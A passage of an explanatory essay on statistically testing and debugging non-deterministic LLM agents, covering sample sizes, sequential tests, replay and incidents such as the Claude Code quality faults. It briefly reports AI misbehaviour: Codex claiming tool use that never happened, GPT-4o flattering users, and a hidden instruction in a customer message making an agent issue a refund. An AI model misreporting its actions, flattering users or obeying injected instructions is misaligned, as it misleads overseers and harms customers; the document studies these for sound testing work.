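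The most common repair in their study was to loosen the test's tolerance, for instance by requiring a lower score. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Uber of how this can go wrong. A test checked that the software made a certain call, but sometimes finished before the call happened. A language model that saw only the test code proposed making the call optional. That stopped the flaky failures, but the test could no longer detect a bug that skipped the call.

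Tests that tolerate differences in wording have the same weakness. "We have approved your loan" and "We have not approved your loan" differ by one word, so a test that accepts similar texts may accept both.

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic developed FLEX, a tool that improves on choosing a tolerance by guesswork. It runs the test repeatedly and sets the limit from the spread of results, especially the extreme values. It proposed repairs for 28 of 35 tests. But if a model already fails in 10% of runs, its failures are part of the spread, and a tolerance fitted to that spread could allow them.

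### Comparing two pass rates

To regression-test a language model, a tester can run the old and new versions many times, judge each answer and check whether the pass rate has fallen. Huo and colleagues describe the correctness of agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that it concerns the whole range of answers an agent might give.

Small samples make this comparison unreliable. If an unchanged system passes 80% of the time and a tester measures it twice with 100 runs each, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so a fall of three points is unremarkable.

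The number of runs needed depends on three choices: the smallest fall worth detecting, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size. With pass rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of runs of each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The terms in square brackets measure how much single results vary. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For false alarms in 5% of comparisons, z_α is 1.96, and for a power of 80%, z_β is 0.84. To detect a fall from 80% to 77%, a tester therefore needs

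$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times 0.20 + 0.77\times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

That is about 2,900 runs of each version, or nearly 6,000 in all. The calculation counts both false rises and false falls as false alarms. Bhardwaj counts only false falls, which reduces the number to about 2,320 runs of each version.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small falls are expensive to detect.

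| Fall in pass rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,940 |
| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 |

Bhardwaj estimates that one run of a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, testing for a three-point fall would cost about $29,000 to $88,000.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If 50 separate tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm in 92% of releases. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, so each test needs more runs.

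Running both versions on the same prompts can lower the cost considerably. Some prompts are easy and others hard, and if each version receives its own random selection, one may get more of the hard ones. Pairing removes this source of variation. The number of prompts needed then depends on d, the share of prompts on which the two versions get different results:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,d - (p_1-p_2)^2\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

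Suppose the old version always passes 70% of prompts, always fails 10%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. Its overall pass rate is 80%. The new version behaves the same way except that it passes the uncertain prompts only 35% of the time, which lowers its overall rate to 77%. The two versions will get different results on 10% of prompts, so the tester needs about 860 prompts, each run once on each version, instead of 2,940.

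Pairing helps only if some prompts are more likely to pass than others. If every prompt had the same 80% chance of passing, all the variation would come from the random draws. Real prompts seem to differ, since the flips and failures in the studies of safety decisions were concentrated in certain requests and scenarios.

A tester who has only 100 prompts can run each one many times. This measures the change on those prompts more precisely, but gives no more information about other prompts.

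### Stopping early

If a tester checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the false alarm rate rises, because random variation can produce a significant difference at any check. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 19% of the time.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method that allows a check after every run, the sequential probability ratio test. Bhardwaj adapts it for agents. The tester chooses two pass rates to distinguish, such as an acceptable 90% and an unacceptable 80%, and keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result would be at 80% than at 90%:

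$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118 \qquad \text{fail: } \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = +0.693$$

One failure therefore cancels out about six passes. To hold the chance of wrongly failing a good agent to about 5% and of wrongly passing a bad one to about 10%, the tester declares a pass when the score falls to −2.25 and a fail when it rises to 2.89. Between those limits, the test continues. If the first twenty trials all pass, the test ends in a pass, and if the first five all fail, it ends in a fail.

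A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 to achieve the same error rates. Wald's test takes about 54 runs on average if the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for a rate of 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54.) If the true rate is around 85%, the average is about 80 runs, and an individual test can take more than 100.

This form of the test compares an agent with a fixed standard. To compare two versions of an agent, a tester can run both on the same prompts and apply Wald's method to the pairs of runs whose results differ. If neither version is better, each should have the better result in about half of those pairs.

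### The inconclusive verdict

Statistical tests sometimes have too little data to decide between pass and fail, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The tester calculates a confidence interval, a range of pass rates compatible with the results. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

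Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of the time, and 45 of 50 runs pass. The measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. Because that range includes 85%, the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 90 passes in 100 runs, where the interval runs from 83% to 95%. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval's lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes. Even five passes in five runs would be inconclusive, because the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

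A release gate is an automatic step that determines whether a new version can be released. Bhardwaj's gate releases the version if every test passes and coverage is high enough, blocks it if any test fails, and otherwise sends it to a person, who can order more runs, read the failed answers, or accept the risk. For tests of dangerous behaviour, it would be safer to hold the release until more runs give a clear result. A gate that counted inconclusive results as passes would give teams a reason to test less, since a very small sample rarely proves a fault.

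Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs per test in everyday development, so a test that needs 54 runs on average will often reach that limit with an inconclusive result.

The rule for comparing two versions also makes the third verdict, "inconclusive", more important than the paper suggests. The rule returns "fail" only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. When the true fall is exactly that minimum, random variation makes the measured fall smaller about half the time. The test can therefore return "fail" in at most about half of these cases, although Bhardwaj's theorem gives a higher rate. With enough runs for 80% power, about 30% of cases will be inconclusive and 20% will pass. Releasing inconclusive versions would let through about half of these regressions, and holding them would reduce that to about a fifth.

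### AgentAssay's results

Bhardwaj put these methods into AgentAssay, an open-source tool released in March 2026. It extends pytest, a common testing program for Python, and connects to ten agent frameworks. A developer states the required pass rate, the error rates and the number of runs, and the tool reports one of the three verdicts.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials at a cost of $227. The trials covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4 in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. Sequential testing needed 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by a test with a fixed number of runs.

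That figure comes from an unusually easy case. Every run in the cost comparison passed, so the sequential test always stopped after the same number of runs. An agent that sometimes failed would have needed more runs. In the example of 90% against 80%, the saving shrinks to about half.

The second main claim is that comparing whole traces can detect changes that pass rates miss. A trace is the record of everything an agent did in a run. AgentAssay reduces each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, describing, for example, the tools used, the number of steps, the length of the answer and the cost. Hotelling's T², a statistical test, then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass rates.

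The comparison is misleading because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no drop to detect. Bhardwaj also hadn't introduced any known faults, so nobody can tell whether the fingerprints detected regressions or harmless differences. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still "in preparation". The paper also gives the detection rate as 79% or 80% in some places.

Comparing traces could still be useful. A support agent might stop checking customers' identities while continuing to give correct answers, and a test of the answers alone would miss it. But an agent can also change its steps harmlessly, so a changed fingerprint is a reason to read some traces but doesn't by itself prove a regression.

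The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't test a new version, which has no traces yet. Bhardwaj created the tool and promotes it in the paper, predicting that its methods will become standard practice. The statistical methods are mostly much older than the tool and don't depend on its results, but someone else needs to test the claims about savings and detection.

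### Testing properties and relations

Measuring a pass rate requires a way to judge text that varies. A property test checks something that should be true of any acceptable answer, whatever its wording, such as that a refund does not exceed the price paid or that a reply stays under 100 words. Ordinary code can check many such properties without the errors of a judge model, but an answer can satisfy them all and still be wrong.

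A metamorphic test compares the answers to two related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either, only how the two should relate. For example, a bank's loan agent should make the same decision if only the applicant's name changes. Bhardwaj lists other relations. Reordering the documents an agent reads shouldn't change the facts in its answer, and asking an agent to tidy a piece of code twice should give much the same result as asking once.

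With random output, a single violation proves little. Suppose the loan agent approves an application 90% of the time under either name. Two independent decisions will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the name has no effect. The tester has to submit the application repeatedly under both names and compare the approval rates. Bhardwaj proposes looking for regressions by comparing how often two versions of an agent violate the relation.

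Zhou and colleagues in effect ran a metamorphic test, since rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning shouldn't turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. They also repeated the original prompts and found no such changes, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes that followed rewording.

Metamorphic tests can't replace other judgements of quality. A loan agent that approved every application would pass a test of whether changing the applicant's name changes the decision. Huo and colleagues list property-based and metamorphic testing among the useful foundations for testing agents, but say that nobody has yet built a comprehensive framework for handling non-determinism across models, tools and memory.

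### When the provider changes the model

Most teams run regression tests when they change their own code, so a provider's change to the model doesn't trigger them. Bhardwaj's example of a silent update was hypothetical, but two events in 2025 show what can happen.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good, and that it had no release test for this kind of flattery. Running the existing tests more often wouldn't have helped, because none of them measured the behaviour that changed.

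The other case was a fault in the service. In August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic said its own evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting. Even if the misdirected requests had failed 20 percentage points more often than usual, the overall pass rate in that hour would have fallen by only about three points, a drop that takes thousands of runs to detect.

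Customers can get some protection by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to a newer model. Pinning protects against an update like the one in April 2025, but the rest of the serving configuration can still change. Anthropic's routing fault affected customers whose requested model hadn't changed. OpenAI's change to its agent service in October 2026 also altered the product around the model. Providers eventually retire old versions too, so pinning only postpones a change of model.

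A team can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of prompts on a schedule, whether or not its own code has changed. Detecting a fall from 93% to 71%, as in Bhardwaj's example, with 80% power would take only about 44 runs before the change and 44 after. In 2016 Google already had a tool that looked for changes in how often a test flaked and tried to identify the cause. If many unrelated tests get worse on the same day, a shared cause such as the provider is more likely than a separate fault in each.

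When a team tests its own edit, it should run the old and new versions on the same day, alternating between them, so that any change the provider makes to the model will usually affect both. Bhardwaj suggests comparing the new version with stored results from the old one, which halves the number of new runs. But if the provider has changed the model since the team stored those results, the effect of that change will look like an effect of the team's edit.

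Some services also store answers and return them when the same request arrives again. Bhardwaj notes that this makes the output look less variable than it is. If a test receives the same stored answer a hundred times, those results count as one run.

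## Reproducing and diagnosing a failure that may not recur

A developer working on a fault report usually reproduces the failure, isolates the conditions that produce it, finds the cause, repairs it, and confirms that the failure is gone. All five steps rely on assumption 4, that engineers can make a failure happen again. With a language model, the developer may send the same prompt the user sent and get a good answer.

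### Seeing the failure again

If a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure probability | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

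Bhardwaj estimates that one run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15, so 299 runs just to see the failure a second time would cost about $1,500 to $4,500.

The developer rarely knows the failure rate p in advance. A single complaint could come from a failure that affects one user in five or one in 100,000. If 299 runs are all clean, the failure may be rarer than 1%, or the developer may have the conditions wrong. More runs help only if the conditions are right.

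The conditions behind a failure are particularly hard to match for agents. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 faults that users reported in four agent projects. Each fault appeared only when the model responded in a certain way and the harness handled the response badly. Many also depended on the length of the session or the state of the user's files. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex automatically shortened a long session's history and left out the edits it had already made. It then drew up a new plan as if it had just started. A developer who reruns the user's last message in a fresh session won't reproduce this failure.

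Someone also has to recognise the failure when it happens. Silent errors, where the agent produces a plausible but wrong result without warning, were the largest group in the study, at 108 of the 255. In one, Codex reported that it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. To find such a failure among 299 runs, a developer would have to compare each report with the record of tool calls. Silent errors would be just as hard to spot if the model's output never varied.

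### The Therac-25

Older software also had failures that its makers couldn't reproduce. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine involved in six known overdose accidents between 1985 and 1987. After one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a faulty switch, modified the machine, and told customers that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement.

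On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electrons, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't make the message appear. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. After an outside firm ruled out an electrical fault, the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, the machine overdosed a second patient, and both patients eventually died.

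The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed. The software could leave its data-entry stage before an operator had finished making corrections. If she corrected the entry within the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, one part of the program kept the settings for X-rays while another moved the equipment into position for electrons. Nothing checked that the two matched. An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the error the next day and failed until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick.

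The program used no randomness. The failure depended on typing speed, a hidden variable of the kind Firesmith and Binder describe, so an engineer who typed slowly could have repeated the test 299 times without a failure. Reruns that pass are evidence only about the conditions of those runs, and this is equally true of a language model.

Without a record of the machine's internal state, investigators could not tell whether a sensor, the software or a mechanical part had caused a failure. Hospitals later asked for a printed audit trail, which might have helped, but Leveson and Turner report that AECL refused because the machine had too little memory.

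### Searching past versions

A developer who can reproduce a failure may then look for the change that introduced it. In the version-control program Git, the command git bisect does this by binary search. The developer names an old version that works and a recent one that doesn't, then tests the version halfway between them. The search continues in the later half of the range if that version passes and in the earlier half if it fails, so 1,000 versions take about ten tests.

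When a binary search is used to find the change that introduced a fault, a single wrong test result sends it to the wrong half of the versions, and it never returns to the other half. Suppose every version since the faulty change fails in 20% of runs and earlier versions never fail. If the search tests ten versions once each and five of them are faulty, it finds the right change only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

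The obvious remedy is to run each version several times and call it good only if every run passes. Twenty runs leave a 1.2% chance of passing a faulty version (0.8²⁰), and 21 runs leave 0.9%. Ten steps can then take up to 210 runs, although the developer can stop testing a version as soon as it fails. At 21 runs each, a search that tests five faulty versions has about a 4.5% chance of passing at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% for the whole search in the worst case takes 31 runs per step.

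This method relies on an asymmetry that *bayesian bisection* (2024) points out: one failure proves that a version is bad, but a clean run doesn't prove that it is good. With a language model, even good versions usually fail sometimes, so a single failure doesn't prove that a version is bad. *Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a search tool for this situation that gives each version a probability of having introduced the change and updates the probabilities after every run.

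In one of its examples, a change lowers the pass rate from 95% to 75%. A failure is then five times as likely after the change as before it (25% against 5%), while a pass is only 1.27 times as likely before it as after. One failure therefore shifts the odds about as much as seven passes shift them the other way. The tool next tests the version whose result is expected to be most informative. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Johnston and Nickell, 2021), from Google, proposes a similar search that accounts for how flaky a test was beforehand, and reports that it needs fewer runs than a binary search with retries.

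Git Bayesect assumes that a single change caused the drop and that the pass rate was steady before and after it. A provider's update can break that assumption, and the update doesn't appear in the team's version history. When a developer tests last month's code today, it calls today's model unless the team has pinned an older one. If the update caused the failures, every version of the code will now fail at the higher rate, so searching them won't find the cause.

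### Replaying a record or running the model again

To see what happened in a failure, a developer can replay the recorded trace, which means feeding the stored model answers and tool results back into the program in their original order. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for agents, calls running it again "a new experiment, not a reproduction." To test why the failure happened, the developer has to run the model again, changing one thing at a time, and compare how often the failure occurs.

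Replay is much older than language models. As *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains, a traditional replay tool logs every input that could vary and injects it at the same point when the program runs again. The paper's own system, AgentRR, uses recordings to help an agent repeat a kind of task it has done before, without trying to reproduce the earlier run exactly.

The two methods need different records.

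| What the log holds | For replaying the trace | For running the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Every model answer, tool call, tool result, error and retry, in order | Essential | Needed for comparison |
| The full text sent to the model at each step, with system prompt, history and tool definitions | Needed to see what the model was responding to | Essential |
| The model name requested and the name the provider reports | Useful | Essential |
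| The sampling and effort settings actually sent | Useful | Essential |
| The version of the harness code | Essential | Essential |
| The state of files and databases at the start | Needed if the code reads them directly | Essential |

The log should hold both model names because a name may not refer to a stable model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both for this reason, along with the exact request sent at each step. Logged settings can also be misleading. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study from IBM, found that some logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had omitted the temperature and the runs had used the provider's default.

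The same study shows that a model can reach the same decision through different steps. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. Its recorded decision was the same all three times in 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, it quarantined the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only once. The 84% may be too high, because the study's program recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer. The program also rewrote the logs of the cases where the decision changed, which were the most interesting ones, and left their tool results blank.

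A rerun also requires a choice between calling tools live and replaying their stored results. Live tools may return different data from last time, so a changed outcome could come from the data or from the model. Stored results avoid this, but only while the agent makes the same calls. If it looks up a different customer, the log has no result to return. NovaFabric's strictest form of replay stops with an error when the program makes a call that doesn't match the record. Huo and colleagues say that current testing frameworks give developers little help with any of this.

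### Private data and hidden settings

A complete log of an agent's work may contain passwords, medical details or a customer's bank records. Some recorders remove secrets before storing anything, but the removed text may include the detail that triggered the failure. NovaFabric can also replace the content with a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. A digest can show that a record is genuine, but nobody can recover the content from it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore warns that such a record can't supply results for a replay.

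*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a log distinguish evidence withheld under a privacy policy from evidence the system never captured. It also advises teams to keep runs they exclude from their results, such as timeouts, and record why they excluded them. Claude's withdrawn refusal rate, which had counted server failures as refusals, is a good reason to do so.

Some of the conditions are hidden from the customer, who can't log which other requests shared the batch and may not learn that a provider has changed its servers. *ReplayLens* (2026) compared two logged runs that used the same model name and the same inputs, and found that 190 of 4,608 matched outputs in one experimental condition differed. The researchers had no sampling seed, request identifier or record of the provider's exact model version. They couldn't establish that every answer was a fresh, independent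 draw, so they didn't treat the difference as an estimate of sampling noise.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

In a long run, an early step often makes the damage inevitable and a later step does it. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. Language models are bad at reading the transcript and naming the responsible step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a public test of this task.

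Shah's alternative is to rerun the agent many times from each step and measure how often the bad outcome recurs. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the developer reruns the agent from the decision step, it might refuse in 60% of runs. If the developer keeps the original decision and reruns from the next step, the agent issues the refund every time. The agent therefore became committed to the refund at the decision step.

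Rerunning from the order lookup would also prevent many refunds, because it gives the agent a new chance to decide. The lookup would then seem to be a cause, although it did no harm. Shah therefore chooses the last step at which a rerun still makes a statistically clear difference.

When a failure happens only if two separate mistakes are both made, correcting either one prevents it, so diagnosing it requires another method. Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps being kept or rerun. In a simulated process where two steps were jointly responsible and a third was irrelevant, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to the third. These tests used artificial processes with known causes, so they show that the calculations work but not how well the method would do on real agents. The reruns must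 also use stand-ins for the real tools, or each one could issue another refund.

Rerunning a 40-step run 100 times from each step would take 4,000 partial runs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tries to predict which recorded events are worth replaying. On previously unseen kinds of trace, its top five choices included 93% of the events that a full replay would have marked important. The method doesn't yet cover replays whose results vary at random.

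### Repairing the fault and confirming the repair

Developers don't always agree on what to fix. Among the 255 faults that Chen and colleagues examined, users proposed changes to the harness or complained about it in 168. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and joined the discussion without settling where to fix the fault in 116. When Codex overwrote a user's edits, for example, the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before writing to it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem needed to be fixed in the model.

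A repair is easier to confirm when it is a check in ordinary code, because the check is deterministic and a recorded failure can test it. *Chronicle*, a Microsoft tool (Chawla and Koul, 2026), does this by replaying part of a trace and running the rest with new code. In one example, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test sends the model's recorded request to the repaired trading tool, without calling the model again, and checks that the tool blocks it.

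In all six of Chawla and Koul's incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The two also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. But the two wrote all six incidents themselves and simulated the model's answers. Each recording also covers only one input, so a repair could block the recorded trade and miss a slightly different one.

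Such a check can also protect users from faults that nobody has reproduced. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. After a different software error caused another Therac-25 overdose in January 1987, AECL added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner note that fixing each software error as it was found had not made the machine safe.

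A repair to the prompt or the model only changes the probability of failure, so the developer has to run the model again to measure it. If 299 runs are all clean, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the original rate was 1% and the repair halved it, all 299 runs would still be clean 22% of the time. Ten clean runs are almost no evidence that the repair worked, because at the original 1% rate they would occur 90% of the time without it.

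### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less reasoning before each answer |
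| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality |

The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and each change affected a different share of traffic. Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

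Anthropic lowered the default effort setting deliberately. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests, medium effort greatly shortened delays and slightly lowered intelligence. Anthropic announced the change in the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. It restored the higher setting after users complained.

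The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, so repeated tests in fresh sessions would have found nothing, much as slow typing failed to reproduce the Therac-25 fault. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the public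 version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error, so a drop this small could be partly chance. Removing the line was still a sensible precaution, since doing so had little downside.

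These were ordinary product faults: a poor choice of default, a coding error and an instruction with a side effect. They would have made Claude Code worse even if the model had always given the same answer to the same input. Variation helped make them harder to notice, because users have good and bad sessions anyway, so one bad session is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Records from many sessions gave stronger evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users sent feedback or posted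 specific, reproducible examples.

Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will run broad evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and release riskier changes gradually. It also gave the code changes behind the session bug to its automated code reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 could find it without reproducing the failure because the bug was in ordinary code.

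## How many runs a safety claim needs

Many safety tests end without a failure. A test with no failures can't show that the failure probability is zero, but it limits how high that probability is likely to be. The limit depends on the number of runs, and with the number typically used, it is higher than many readers would guess.

### What a clean test shows

A developer who wants to reproduce a failure works out the number of runs from the failure probability p. After n clean runs, a tester can use the same formula in reverse. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets the chance of a clean test to 5% and solves for p:

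$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. The result is a 95% upper bound, which means that if the true failure probability were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million similar requests to the service would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases.

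| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

Medicine has used the same rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations on more than 30 patients, none of whom had complications. Drug companies use it for side effects that nobody saw during trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement.

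AI developers also publish results with no observed failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give several examples and comment that "zero is not a rate". In one, a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no instance of a certain kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%. A reported rate of 0.0% is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because a test of 100 runs and a test of 100,000 can both produce it.

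### When the bound is too low

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the test prompts resemble those the system will receive in use, and that the judge misses no failures. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate could be well above 3/n.

Runs aren't independent if a service returns a stored answer to a repeated request, or if many prompts are closely related. A tester might write 100 prompts and have software reword each one ten times. If all the versions of a prompt pass or fail together, the 1,000 results contain no more information than 100 would, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

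Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests of general ability. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the connection between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error of the score, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 unrelated questions.

The choice of prompts matters. Suppose a model fails only on questions about medicine doses, and fails on 6% of those. If 10 of the 1,000 test prompts are about doses, there is a 54% chance that all ten pass, in which case the tester will report a rate below 0.3%. If one in ten real users asks about doses, the actual failure rate is 0.6%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave the same warning about ordinary software, noting that the same operating system can be much more reliable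 at one site than at another. Attackers are an extreme case because they look for prompts that make the model fail, so a bound measured on ordinary users' prompts doesn't apply to them.

A judge that catches only a share s of the failures raises the bound to 3/(sn). The disagreement between Larsen's two judges over full compliance suggests that this share can be low. If a judge misses half of all failures, 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.6%. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, more runs won't reveal it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's side effects when they report that it had none.

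### More prompts or more repeats

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs could try 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. The better choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Some of it arises because the tester has only a sample of all possible prompts, and some because the model's answer to each prompt varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. With n prompts run k times each, the variance of the average failure rate is

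$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nk}$$

The between-prompt variance measures how much the failure probability, p, differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance measures how much results vary across runs of the same prompt, and equals p(1 − p) averaged over the prompts. Both contribute to the variance of the estimated failure rate. Testing more prompts reduces both contributions, but repeating each prompt more times reduces only the within-prompt contribution.

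Miller works through an example in which the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
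| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

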